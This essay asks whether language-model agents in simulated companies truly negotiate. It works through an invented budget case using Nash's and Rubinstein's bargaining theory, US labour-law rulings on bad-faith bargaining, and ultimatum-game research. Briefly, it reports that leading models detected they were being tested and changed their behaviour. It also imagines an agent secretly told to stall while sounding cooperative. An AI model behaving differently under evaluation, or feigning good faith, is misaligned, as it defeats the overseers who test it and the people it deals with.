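# Do Language-Model Agents in a Simulated Company Negotiate, or Only Produce Text That Looks Like Negotiation?

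## The question and the simulated company

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a role, a goal, a memory and the ability to send messages or use software tools. Researchers have begun to staff simulated companies with these agents. One agent acts as finance director, another runs marketing, a third writes code, and they exchange messages as colleagues would. Eventually two of them have competing claims on the same money or the same week of a programmer's time, and they start making each other offers.

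People disagree about whether this is negotiation, which here means an exchange of offers between parties with partly opposed goals, each free to refuse, that aims at a joint decision. A sceptic holds that the agents do not negotiate, because they lack the wants and fears that lead people to do so, and that they only produce negotiation-like text, which has the form of offers and concessions. The answer matters to anyone who treats a simulated budget round as evidence about real ones, or who lets an agent negotiate on their behalf.

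### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word fragment that might come next. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Repeating these steps produces whole paragraphs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Much of this material is text that people wrote, which presumably includes salary disputes in novels, manuals on haggling and forum posts about past negotiations. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples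 and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Because these rewards change the weights according to whether an output succeeded, not everything in a finished model comes from imitating human text.

A trained model has no role or task until it receives a prompt, the text given to it before it produces anything. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a test of how models move money around a firm, uses a typical prompt. It makes the model the CEO of a named company with several business units, then lists the months of cash left, the debt, the growth rate and the board's priority. The rules that follow cap the total amount that may move, set a floor and a ceiling for each unit, list the locked units, and require the sums taken away to equal the sums added. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights,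 so the same model will produce a chief executive's plan in one run and a union representative's reply in the next if prompted to do so.

Developers turn a model that answers once into an agent that works through an afternoon by adding software around it, which they call scaffolding. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. At each step, the software sends the model a prompt with the history so far and the latest observation, such as a web page or the result of a command. The model's output names the next action, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. The model itself retains nothing between steps. An agent "remembers" an earlier offer only because the software saved the text and included it in a later prompt.

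### Companies staffed by agents

Xu and colleagues built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software start-up with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat service. It has seventeen simulated employees, each with a name, age and job title, such as Sarah Johnson, 42, the chief technology officer, and David Wong, 45, the finance director. A language model writes everything they say, and in the main experiments Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all of them. The agent under test joins them and receives one of 175 tasks. A program then checks which milestones the agent has reached, and a language model uses set criteria to grade work that the program cannot check.

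In one task, the agent has to collect equipment requests without exceeding a department's budget. It adds up the items, finds the total too high, and persuades a simulated colleague to ask for less. Xu and colleagues write that the agent "negotiates" with the colleague, and present this as an example of effective communication. They do not argue for using that word, and did not need to for their purposes, but the sceptic objects that they were not entitled to use it.

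A failure from the same experiments illustrates the complaint. An agent asked a simulated colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi and said she would be a great person to connect with. Although the agent had phrased its question well, it never wrote to her and treated the task as finished.

Such blunders are now weak grounds for scepticism, though. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, which used a 2025 model, completed 30% of their tasks. In a newer and different test, *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully met the requirements of 74.4% of 406 office tasks. The simulated offices have also grown. OfficeTown has 23 organisations whose members have private files and can approve some things but not others. One organisation, a financial-modelling firm, ran for 181 simulated days, during which its files grew in number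 from 27 to nearly 500.

Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a year at a software company of 15 agents in technology, marketing and strategy. They list "budget negotiation" among the adjustments between the company's units. In this procedure, a structured prompt revises one unit's plan in light of feedback from another. Researchers therefore already use "negotiation" both for a conversation between two agents and for updating a plan, which is a reason not to rely on their terminology to decide whether agents negotiate.

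### The budget case

The equipment episode comes from a test of general office work, and it is hard to tell from it what either side had to protect. An invented case makes this clearer. Two agents head marketing and engineering in a simulated company. They have $100,000 to divide, and both must accept the division. Marketing's prompt contains a private instruction to accept no less than $35,000, and engineering's contains one to accept no less than $50,000. Each figure is a limit, the worst deal a party would accept before walking away. Economists call it a reservation value.

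If marketing gets *m* dollars, engineering gets 100,000 − *m*, so a deal respects both limits only if *m* lies between 35,000 and 50,000. The two limits together take up $85,000, which leaves $15,000 to bargain over. Any split in that range is acceptable to both heads, but each dollar one gains, the other loses. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, define an AI organisation as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. The two heads' goals only partly overlap, and if they overlapped fully, the heads would have nothing to bargain about.

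The software keeps the limits private by controlling what goes into each agent's prompt. The same model may write both sides of the conversation, but marketing's limit never appears in engineering's prompt. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a simulated company with a similar separation. Each agent acts for one employee, sees only what that employee can see, and starts a new turn when the employee receives a message.

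In an invented example of the talks, marketing first asks for $60,000 and points out that the company has already announced the spring launch. "I can't do that," engineering replies. "The migration costs $65,000 if we do it properly, and my team will be furious if I come back with half a budget." Marketing offers to take $45,000 if engineering lends it a developer for two weeks in March. Engineering offers one week and asks for $57,000. "I'm not happy about it," marketing writes, "but fine. $43,000 for me, $57,000 for you, and I get the developer." Engineering confirms, and the software records the split.

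Marketing ends up $8,000 above its limit and engineering $7,000 above its own. Neither disclosed its limit, and the $65,000 engineering mentioned was well above the least it would have accepted. Between two people, this would be an ordinary half-hour negotiation. But here the furious team, the launch and the developer to be lent don't exist. Whether anything in marketing's agent was unhappy is an open question, though the sceptic thinks the answer is obviously no.

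### The sceptic's argument

Written out, the argument has three premises.

1. People bargain out of felt motivations, that is, wants and emotions that there is something it is like to have, such as the fear of losing a job.
2. Language models know bargaining only from text, and they feel nothing.
3. Behaviour that no felt motivation drives is not bargaining.

Therefore the agents in a simulated company produce only negotiation-like text.

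The argument has no standard published source. Wang, Tang and He (2025) come closest to stating it in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, a critique of using language models to simulate societies. They write that people act from motivations that come from living, from emotions and from achievements, whereas models lack "intrinsic motivations, emotions, and consciousness" and work from patterns in their training data. One of their examples is a person who deals differently with others after being betrayed; the training data lack life histories of that kind. This is roughly premises 1 and 2, applied to human conduct in general.

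They do not discuss bargaining, however, or assert anything like premise 3. They object that simulations imitate people poorly, though they think better data and better design could help. They recommend the method anyway because it is cheap and works at scale. An agent that imitates a human negotiator poorly might still be negotiating, just as a chess program that plays unlike any grandmaster is still playing chess.

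*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by an overlapping team, is further from the sceptic's position. It lists the poor modelling of human incentives as one of several design flaws, and much of its evidence concerns measurable differences between agents and people. For example, agents in economic simulations are less averse to losses than people are and discount the future more steeply. An agent that gives less weight to losses may well strike different bargains from a person's, but the claim that it strikes no bargains at all also requires premise 3.

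The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 without premise 1. Premise 1 only makes premise 3 attractive, because wants and fears accompany bargaining in every familiar case and so look like part of what bargaining is. That inference needs its own argument, since a heartbeat also accompanies human bargaining and isn't part of its definition. The sceptic can reply that feelings, unlike a heartbeat, explain the offers, since a frightened person concedes sooner. This reply has some merit. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), an experiment on emotion in negotiating agents, cites a large body of work in economics and psychology finding that emotions strongly influence how human negotiations turn out. But emotions can strongly influence bargaining without being necessary for it.

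Premise 2 makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The claim about text has considerable support. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of language-model agents with older kinds of bargaining software, notes that a language-model agent does not calculate a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own). It draws on human writing for its concessions, framing and appeals to fairness. Reinforcement learning makes the word "only" doubtful, but this does not affect the conclusion, which depends on the other claim, that the models feel nothing. That claim is unsettled. An agent could in principle have learned everything it knows from books and still have wants. Someone who rejects premise 3 instead does not need to settle whether machines feel anything.

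### Three doubts that do not depend on feelings

A sceptic could doubt that the agents are negotiating whether or not they have feelings. Two actors performing a scripted quarrel over a budget might become really angry, but they still would not be negotiating. The agents in the simulated company might lack whatever the actors lack.

One candidate is a stake, meaning what a party, or someone it acts for, stands to gain or lose by the outcome. The $100,000 in the budget case buys nothing, so no campaign would have shrunk if marketing had received $10,000. The models' behaviour may even reflect this, since Wang, Wu and colleagues cite work in which leading models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. *Trilemma* used other models to search its simulated company for signs that it was a test. This doubt about simulations does not apply in the same form to the all-agent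 start-up HurumoAI, or to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents bargained for real people who then met to swap the goods.

It is also unclear whether the words bind anyone. For a statement to be a commitment, the speaker has to be bound by it, so that going back on it counts as a breach. Engineering promised a developer for a week in March. If the simulation stops in February, or the software drops that message from engineering's history, the promise leaves no trace and nobody can complain of a breach. OfficeTown partly addresses this by recording outstanding commitments and showing the model selected entries at each new activation. But an agent can ignore a reminder, and it is unclear whom that would wrong.

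Finally, the offers may not depend on the parties' interests. This doubt is the easiest to test, by raising marketing's limit from $35,000 to $48,000 and running the talks again with nothing else changed. A negotiator would now refuse $43,000. If the agent still settles at $43,000 after the same remarks about the spring launch, its offers followed the usual course of such conversations and not the limit it had to protect. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reported similar behaviour in models that are now old, some of which bargained in much the same way whatever the scenario or context. Such an agent would only be producing text that looks like negotiation, even if it turned out to feel a great deal.

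## What counts as negotiating

The working definition of negotiation does not include feelings. Economists and labour lawyers defined bargaining decades before language models existed, so they had no stake in whether machines could do it. This history should ease a sceptic's reasonable suspicion that feelings were left out to get a convenient answer.

### Bargaining in economic theory

The standard starting point is John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. In the simple case Nash analysed, neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. His examples include trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union.

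Nash wrote of the bargainers' "desires" and "satisfaction", which sound like the sceptic's words, but his mathematics assumes much less. He assumed that each bargainer can compare any two prospects, including gambles such as an even chance of a Buick or a Cadillac, and either prefer one or rank them equal. The rankings must be consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With a few more assumptions, he could give each bargainer a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred prospects. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so a utility of 10 doesn't mean ten units of pleasure. The theory applies to anyone who ranks outcomes consistently, whatever the ranking feels like. Nash had no reason to ask the separate question of whether a ranking that nobody feels should be called a "preference".

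In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) separated the search for mutually profitable arrangements from the division of the gains, where more for one party means less for the other. He was more interested in the division, and in why people end up with one deal and not another. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know the range of prices that each would prefer to no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other knows it, so the range itself gives them no reason to settle on a particular price. One side eventually concedes because it expects that the other won't, and each side's expectations are partly about what the other expects.

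Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, extended this to war, strikes and the disciplining of children. He counted a situation as bargaining if one party's ability to achieve its ends depends to an important degree on what the other decides. The theory does not apply if the parties have no conflict, or if they share no interest, even in avoiding a mutual disaster.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled haggling as a mathematical game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and the other player either accepts the proposal or makes the next one. Both lose from delay, because each values a deal in the next round at only a fraction of what the same deal is worth now.

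### Nash's solution of the budget case

Nash wanted a rule for picking one deal out of all the possible ones, and he set three requirements. The rule must never pick a deal if another would make both parties better off. If the situation is symmetrical, both parties must gain equally. And removing deals that the rule would not have picked must not change which deal it picks. Given that the units of utility are arbitrary, he proved that only one rule meets these requirements. It multiplies the two parties' gains over what each would get with no agreement, and picks the deal with the largest product.

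In the budget case, let engineering receive *x* thousand dollars, so that marketing receives 100 − *x*. A deal exactly at a head's limit is worth no more to it than walking away, so the gains count from the limits. Engineering's limit is 50 and its gain is *x* − 50. Marketing's limit is 35 and its gain is (100 − *x*) − 35, which is 65 − *x*. Nash's rule selects the *x* that makes this product as large as possible:

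(*x* − 50)(65 − *x*)

The two gains always add up to 15, because the limits leave $15,000 to divide, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each head therefore gains 7.5, so *x* is 57.5, which gives engineering $57,500 and marketing $42,500. Calculus gives the same answer, since the product expands to −*x*² + 115*x* − 3,250, and its slope, 115 − 2*x*, is zero at 57.5. If engineering got $64,000 instead, the gains would be 14 and 1, and their product would be 14, compared with 56.25 for the equal split.

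This calculation leaves out the developer engineering lends for a week. It also treats every dollar as worth the same to each department head, an approximation Nash used for small enough sums.

If marketing's limit rises to $48,000, only $2,000 remains to divide, and the same rule gives marketing $49,000 and engineering $51,000. A researcher can therefore rerun the talks with the higher limit and check whether, and how far, the settlement moves.

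Rubinstein's game gives nearly the same split. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of any gain by a tenth for both heads, and marketing proposes first. Marketing has to offer engineering as much as engineering could get by refusing and proposing a round later. If a proposer's share of the $15,000 is *s*, the other's share, 1 − *s*, must equal 0.9*s*, so *s* is 1/1.9, or about 53%. Marketing gets about $42,900 and engineering about $57,100. The split approaches Nash's equal gains as both heads become more patient.

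Both calculations assume that each side knows the other's limit. Marketing and engineering don't, so they open with high demands and exaggerate their costs. The figures are therefore a benchmark for their talks but can't be used to predict how the talks will end.

### The shared conditions and the place of feeling

Between them, these accounts contain four conditions for negotiating.

- The parties have separate ends, so that they rank some of the possible deals differently.
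- Each has a prospect of gaining by agreement.
- What each party offers or accepts depends on how the other replies, or on how it expects the other to reply.
- Each is free to refuse.

Nash's model consists of a set of possible deals and a solution, with no offers, so the condition about replies comes from Schelling and Rubinstein. The condition has to cover expected replies because perfectly informed players in Rubinstein's game settle on the first offer. A prospect of gain is also enough for negotiation. If marketing's limit were $55,000, no division would satisfy both heads, but they might need an afternoon of negotiating to find that out.

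None of these conditions refers to feelings. The closest is Schelling's assumption, in the 1960 book, that the parties act on "a conscious calculation of advantages", and a sceptic could object to the word "conscious". But Schelling adopted the assumption to make theories easier to build, and he warned that the results might be a caricature of real behaviour. He wrote that threats, arms races and cheating can be hot-headed or cool-headed, and he treated them as cool-headed without claiming that they are. He had also heard that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, a carelessness about injury that makes them harder to threaten. He took this as a sign that people can grasp the principles of strategy without calculating. Anger appears in the 1956 essay mainly as something that can make a tactic fail, as when Schelling imagines a house seller so enraged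 by a buyer's manoeuvre that, out of spite, he refuses to sell.

*Getting to Yes*, the handbook by Roger Fisher, William Ury and, in later editions, Bruce Patton, supports the sceptic's argument better. It distinguishes positions, the demands people state, from interests, their reasons for making them. The EDR Blog of the University of Utah's law school quotes the handbook's definition of interests as "needs, desires, concerns, and fears". The blog's own example is a quarrel between children over candy, in which one child may be hungry and another may feel unfairly treated. In the budget case, $60,000 is marketing's opening position and the spring launch is its interest. Marketing could accept a developer in place of some of the money only because it wanted the money for the launch.

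Desires and fears are feelings, at least in the people Fisher and Ury wrote for, but the interests in a negotiation need not be the negotiator's own. A lawyer settling a case attends to what the client fears, and can do this well without caring about the outcome. Schelling gives the example of a buyer's agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay at most $16,000 for a house. He had no doubt that this agent was bargaining, and a language-model agent with a limit in its prompt is in a very similar position.

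The sceptic can fairly reply that the client or the directors feel something. But this reply gives up part of premise 3, because it moves the requirement of feeling from the negotiator to the principal, the person or body the negotiator acts for. An unfeeling agent that bargained for a person would then meet the requirement.

### Persuasion, joint problem-solving, auctions and scripts

Several activities look like negotiation but lack one of the four conditions. Persuasion changes what the other side believes or wants, and the persuader may offer nothing in return. If marketing convinces engineering that the migration can wait until autumn, engineering may ask for less money without receiving anything in exchange. By this standard, the agent in TheAgentCompany that talked a colleague into trimming an equipment request was probably persuading rather than negotiating. The two often mix, since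 negotiators spend much of their time explaining why an offer is better than it looks.

Two engineers tracing a fault in the same program also make proposals that the other can reject. But they want the same result, so once one finds the fault, the other has no reason to hold out. Most real negotiations combine this joint problem-solving with dividing the gains. In Nash's example, two friends, Bill and Jack, can swap belongings but have no money. Under his rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. They could work out together which swaps would leave both better off. But if Jack kept the knife, he would gain 7 and Bill would still gain 6, so their interests conflict over the knife.

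Schelling listed auctions among the forms of bargaining, so whether to count them as negotiation is partly a matter of choice. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits a single figure and a rule determines the winner. The bidders may guess at each other's figures, but nobody responds to an offer or makes a concession. If the company's finance director asked both heads for sealed requests and divided the $100,000 in proportion to them, the heads would have opposed interests but would not be negotiating with each other.

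A person reading from a fixed script can say every sentence of a negotiation, but no reply will change the next line. Other scripts respond to replies to varying degrees. Suppose a telephone company gives its staff three discounts to offer, one after another, to customers who threaten to cancel. The offers depend only slightly on the replies, and a caller who knows about the third discount can get it by refusing the first two. A script becomes hard to distinguish from a plan when it has more branches and a goal determines which one the employee takes.

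### Explicit goals and learned rhetoric

Older bargaining software was a script of this kind that people could inspect. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes the beliefs, goals and plans of traditional agents, including these, as explicitly programmed. A programmer writing a negotiator for marketing might have given it a rule for making concessions and a utility function that counted one point for each $1,000 above $35,000 and four points for each week of a developer's time. If the rule lowered the demand by $2,000 every round until engineering accepted, the program would be running a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody takes it. The program would satisfy all four conditions if the size of each concession depended instead on how much engineering had just conceded.

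Hardly anyone would say that such a program has feelings. Premise 3 therefore commits the sceptic to saying that it never bargained, even when it got its owner a better price from a human opponent. The sceptic can accept this and reply that the label "automated negotiation" doesn't prove that the program negotiates. But the premise becomes harder to defend, because it must now apply to a few lines of arithmetic as well as to chatbots.

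A language-model agent's goal is a sentence in a prompt, and its methods come from patterns in billions of weights, so nobody can read a utility function off it in this way. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two agents play a version of Rubinstein's game as buyer and seller, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model that is now long out of date. Rubinstein's theory represents patience as a number, but Deng and colleagues described it in words, telling an agent either that it was patient or that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. They then calculated the numerical patience implied by the final prices and found that the "busy" prompts lowered it. In runs where both agents knew each other's limits, the researchers also varied the seller's limit. Although the agents bargained in ordinary sentences, the seller's share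 of the gap between the two limits stayed roughly constant, as Rubinstein's theory predicts.

In early trials, the agents tended to compromise on the minimum acceptable price and sometimes treated it as a target. Deng and colleagues mostly fixed this by repeating in the prompt that the minimum was absolute. A program with a correctly written utility function cannot confuse a limit with a target. A model trained on human text may well do so, perhaps because people who announce their "absolute minimum" often accept less. An agent that aims for its own limit has a badly specified goal, and giving it feelings would not obviously fix that.

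### Surface bargaining

American labour lawyers use the term "surface bargaining" for going through the motions of negotiation with no intention of reaching agreement. In wage disputes, officials have had to decide whether people who met and exchanged proposals were truly bargaining. The sceptic draws a similar distinction between negotiation and text that merely has its form, but the labour disputes involve people, whose capacity for feeling nobody doubts.

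Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and "confer in good faith" about wages, hours and working conditions, but it does not require either side to agree to a proposal or make a concession. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the Act, and its guide for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, lists breaches such as failing to meet at reasonable intervals. With some exceptions, employers also may not change wages before the talks reach agreement or an overall deadlock.

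Even a party that has bargained in bad faith can still refuse a particular term. In *H. K. Porter* (1970), the National Labor Relations Board found that a company had refused to deduct union dues from its workers' pay solely to prevent a contract, and ordered the company to agree to the deduction. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board could require the two sides to negotiate but could not make either accept a particular term.

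A party may therefore reject every proposal and still be bargaining lawfully, provided it sincerely wants an agreement. The NLRB judges sincerity by the party's whole conduct, and a much-cited list of warning signs comes from its 1984 decision in *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower*. The union there represented the hotel's maintenance staff, whose contract was about to expire. The hotel's spokesman, Jack Colorton, called the union's proposals excessive and rejected them all "categorically". He spoke for about 45 minutes on the economy and asked for a one-year extension of the old contract, a request he repeated from May to July. In October the hotel offered a raise of 20 cents an hour, starting the following May. When the union's negotiator said he saw no change in the hotel's position, Colorton replied, "Well, that fulfills our obligation."

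A judge concluded that the hotel had bargained with no serious intent to settle its differences with the union. The Board reversed the decision. It named seven kinds of conduct that suggest bad faith:

- delaying tactics
- unreasonable demands
- changing working conditions unilaterally during the talks
- trying to bypass the union
- sending a negotiator without enough authority
- withdrawing terms already agreed
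- scheduling meetings arbitrarily

The Board found none of these at the hotel. It counted in the hotel's favour its attendance at 13 sessions, its offer of 20 cents, an earlier contract that the two sides had negotiated, and their agreement in principle on sick leave. The Board decided that this was hard bargaining and that a party may stand firm if it reasonably believes that its position is fair or that it is strong enough to prevail. The facts were undisputed, so the judge and the Board had inferred opposite intentions from the same conduct.

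General Electric lost a case that tests a different part of the definition. Its method, called Boulwareism after its vice-president Lemuel Boulware, was to work out what it thought was right, make a single offer and refuse to haggle. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, a law-review article, notes that on its face this seems able to produce the same results as ordinary asking and bidding, and more efficiently. In *General Electric Company*, however, the NLRB found bad faith in the company's overall approach, its take-it-or-leave-it proposal on accident insurance, its attempts to deal separately with local branches of the union and its delay in supplying information. General Electric presumably wanted a contract, but it didn't intend its offers to change with the union's replies, which makes it similar to the reader of a script.

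A party's proposals can also be evidence of bad faith. In another case, the NLRB agreed with a judge that an employer's proposals, including one to cut most of the affected workers' pay by about 5%, were "not designed to reach agreement". The NLRB has also said it may infer bad faith when an employer's proposals, taken together, would leave workers with substantially fewer rights and less protection than having no contract. This inference is sensible because, in Nash's theory, nobody gains by accepting a deal that is worse than no agreement. A party that offers only such deals is probably not trying to reach an agreement.

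### The labour-law test and the two agents

The Act doesn't cover software, but the Board's reasoning applies easily to the budget case. Both heads took part, gave reasons, moved from their opening figures and traded a developer's time for money. A reader with only the transcript would find none of the seven signs. A longer negotiation might produce one by accident. For example, if the software dropped an early message from engineering's history, engineering might reopen a point it had already conceded. This would look like withdrawing an agreed term, when the agent had only lost the record of it.

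Sceptics have some reason to say that this examination misses the point. The Board requires a "sincere purpose to find a basis of agreement" and treats conduct as evidence of that purpose. Conduct is fairly good evidence for people, who seldom attend 13 meetings and trade concessions without some purpose. It is weaker evidence for a language model, because a model trained on thousands of written negotiations could reproduce the outward signs of good faith whether or not anything in it was directed at a deal.

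Researchers can rerun the same talks between agents with different offers, which the Board could not do with Colorton. Suppose engineering's prompt secretly instructed it to sound cooperative but keep marketing talking until the end of the quarter, when last year's division of the budget would renew automatically. For several rounds, its messages might read exactly like those of an honest negotiator. But if marketing made generous offers, an agent that aimed at a deal would accept $60,000, while a stalling agent would object even to $90,000. Rerunning the talks therefore separates an agent that aims at agreement from one that only appears to, without requiring researchers to know what either one feels.

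The labour cases offer little support for the objection that a real purpose has to be felt, and that neither agent therefore has a purpose in the required sense. An employer who detests unions and dreads signing a contract has strong feelings about the talks, and those feelings may be why he bargains only on the surface. In Atlanta, the Board attributed good faith to ACL Corporation, which, as a company, has no feelings of its own. The people who spoke for it presumably had some, but the Board did not ask about them.

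## What feelings do in human bargaining

Feelings matter in negotiations between people, even though the National Labor Relations Board could ignore what Jack Colorton felt. Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, a doctoral thesis on anger and happiness in bargaining, cites Davidson and Greenhalgh (1999) for the view that there will be no negotiation if two parties disagree but neither reacts emotionally. This view is close to the sceptic's premise 3, though Davidson and Greenhalgh presumably weren't thinking of machines.

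The claim is hard to assess while "feelings" covers everything from dread to fondness. In bargaining, feelings do at least four jobs:

- They give outcomes their value. A head of marketing who dreads cancelling the spring launch will give up more to save it.
- They signal limits. Anger at an offer suggests that the angry party has little left to concede.
- They make threats and promises credible. People believe a threat more readily from someone who looks furious enough to carry it out.
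- They sustain relationships. Guilt and gratitude lead people to return favours that nobody could force them to return.

Premise 1 is right to the extent that feelings do these jobs in people. Premise 3 depends on a stronger claim: either that only something felt could do these jobs, or that an exchange would not be bargaining if something unfelt did them.

### Refusing an unfair offer

Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a division of a sum such as $10 to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything, and the game ends either way. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) reports that, in practice, the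 most common offer is about half, and responders refuse offers of about a fifth of the money about half the time.

The ultimatum game is a bare form of bargaining, with one offer and no haggling. Researchers like it because a responder who refuses gives up money for no financial gain, so something other than greed must explain the refusal. Anger is the obvious candidate, and responders often report feeling it.

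Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 responders for signs of emotion, tracking changes in blood oxygen. Each responder got ten offers that supposedly came from ten people they had just met, and the same ten offers from a computer. Half were even splits of $10, and the rest left the responder with $3, $2 or $1. The researchers told the responders that no partner would learn how they had treated the others, so a refusal couldn't earn them a reputation for toughness. The responders accepted every even split. They refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often from a person than from a computer.

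Unfair offers from people raised activity in the anterior insula, which earlier studies had linked to anger and disgust, and offers of $1 raised it more than offers of $2. Responders with a stronger insula response refused more of the unfair offers. The correlation was about 0.45 on the right side of the brain, so insula activity there accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in how often responders refused. Unfair offers also raised activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, but that activity alone did not predict refusals. Sanfey and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a conflict between resisting unfairness and making money.

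This fits premise 1, but a correlation among 19 people can't show that a feeling caused the refusals. Hunger and thirst also activate the insula, so activity there doesn't necessarily indicate anger.

Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, found a way to separate the refusal of an offer from the feeling about it. Their 34 Italian volunteers played as responders to offers of €1 to €5 out of €10, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for the next participant, who would get a share of the money. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so gives a rough measure of emotional arousal.

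The volunteers refused 35.7% of the offers when they played for themselves and 38.1% when they played for the next person, a difference small enough to be chance. Their arousal, measured by skin response, did differ. It averaged 0.56 standard deviations above their own mean just before they refused €1 for themselves, but 0.09 below it before they refused €1 for someone else, about the same as when they accepted. They turned down only 8.8% of the offers when a computer offered the next person a sum with no proposer involved, so carelessness with other people's money doesn't alone explain the refusals.

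When the volunteers decided on another person's behalf, their arousal was no higher before refusing than before accepting. It should have been at least slightly higher if even a weak feeling had driven the refusals. A weak feeling might have been enough, since refusing lost the volunteers no money, and they said afterwards that €1 offers to the next person felt bad, though less bad than €1 offers to themselves. Civai and colleagues suggest a less emotional motive, that responders as a group do better if proposers expect them to refuse unfair offers.

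The review *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* describes a later scanning experiment in which the anterior insula responded to unfair offers whether people were playing for themselves or for others. So some of the activity that Sanfey and colleagues recorded may have come from noticing unfairness, which a person can do without much emotion.

### Patients with blunted emotions

Brain damage offers a more direct test, because it can weaken feelings while leaving intelligence largely intact. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed research on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and report that such damage often blunts emotion. The patients' skin responses to disturbing pictures are weaker, and Vietnam veterans with this injury had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress than other veterans. However,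 some experiments found that the patients had normal moods and regret.

In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) gave seven patients with this damage 22 offers to split $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. If anger makes people refuse unfair offers and the damage dulled that anger, the patients should have accepted more of them. Koenigs and Tranel concluded that the region normally regulates emotion, so damage to it leaves anger unchecked.

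That explanation is hard to reconcile with other findings. Patients with the same damage are unusually willing to say that one should push a man in front of a trolley to save several others, and researchers usually attribute this to too little emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that no simple account based on altered emotion can explain both results.

Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino (2009), in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, suspected that the money had become less attractive to the patients. They compared seven patients with six people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 14 healthy people. In one version of the game, each offer appeared as a line on a screen and payment came later. In another, the responder also received an envelope containing the cash and could open it on accepting the offer.

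When the offer was only a line on the screen, the patients accepted far fewer unfair offers than either of the other groups. When the envelope of cash was in front of them, they accepted about as many as the others did. The cash raised their estimated chance of accepting by 54 percentage points, while healthy people showed no significant change. Unchecked anger is a poor explanation for the patients' refusals, because they reported no more anger than the other groups, and the skin responses of the five patients measured didn't rise for unfair offers as healthy people's did. The groups were small, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of seeing the money from the effect of getting it at once. Still, the patients presumably understood that €2 is more than nothing, but a promised €2 didn't matter enough to them to accept it.

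This result supports the sceptic's view. Knowing that one outcome is better doesn't seem to be enough to make people choose it. They must also give it weight, and the brain region that helps them do so is closely tied to emotion. Schneider and Koenigs describe similar evidence from a card game with profitable and losing decks. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the losing decks, and their skin conductance rises just before they draw from one. The patients keep drawing from the losing decks and show no such rise.

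But the weight may not be a feeling. The same review reports that the damage can make preferences inconsistent, so that a patient who chooses X over Y and Y over Z may then choose Z over X. Nash's theory rules out such inconsistency, but a ranking can be consistent whether or not anyone feels it. The patients also kept bargaining. They accepted higher offers more often, and no researcher proposed that their refusals weren't really refusals. But they still had feelings, though blunted ones. Nobody can recruit people who feel nothing, so experiments like these will never show directly how such a person would bargain.

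### Anger as evidence of a limit

A negotiator's feelings also affect the other side. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) reports three experiments on this, and van Kleef's thesis describes the first in detail. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam each played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and bargained by computer over price, warranty and service contract. A private chart listed the points each term was worth. For example, a price of $150 earned 400 points and a price of $110 earned none.

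The buyer was a program, though the students thought it was another student. It made everyone the same six offers, which rose from 110 points to 285 out of a possible 760. After three of the rounds, the students read a note supposedly from the buyer, explaining what he or she meant to offer next and why. The notes were angry for some students and happy for others, and they included a few typing errors to make them look real. A control group learned nothing about the buyer's mood.

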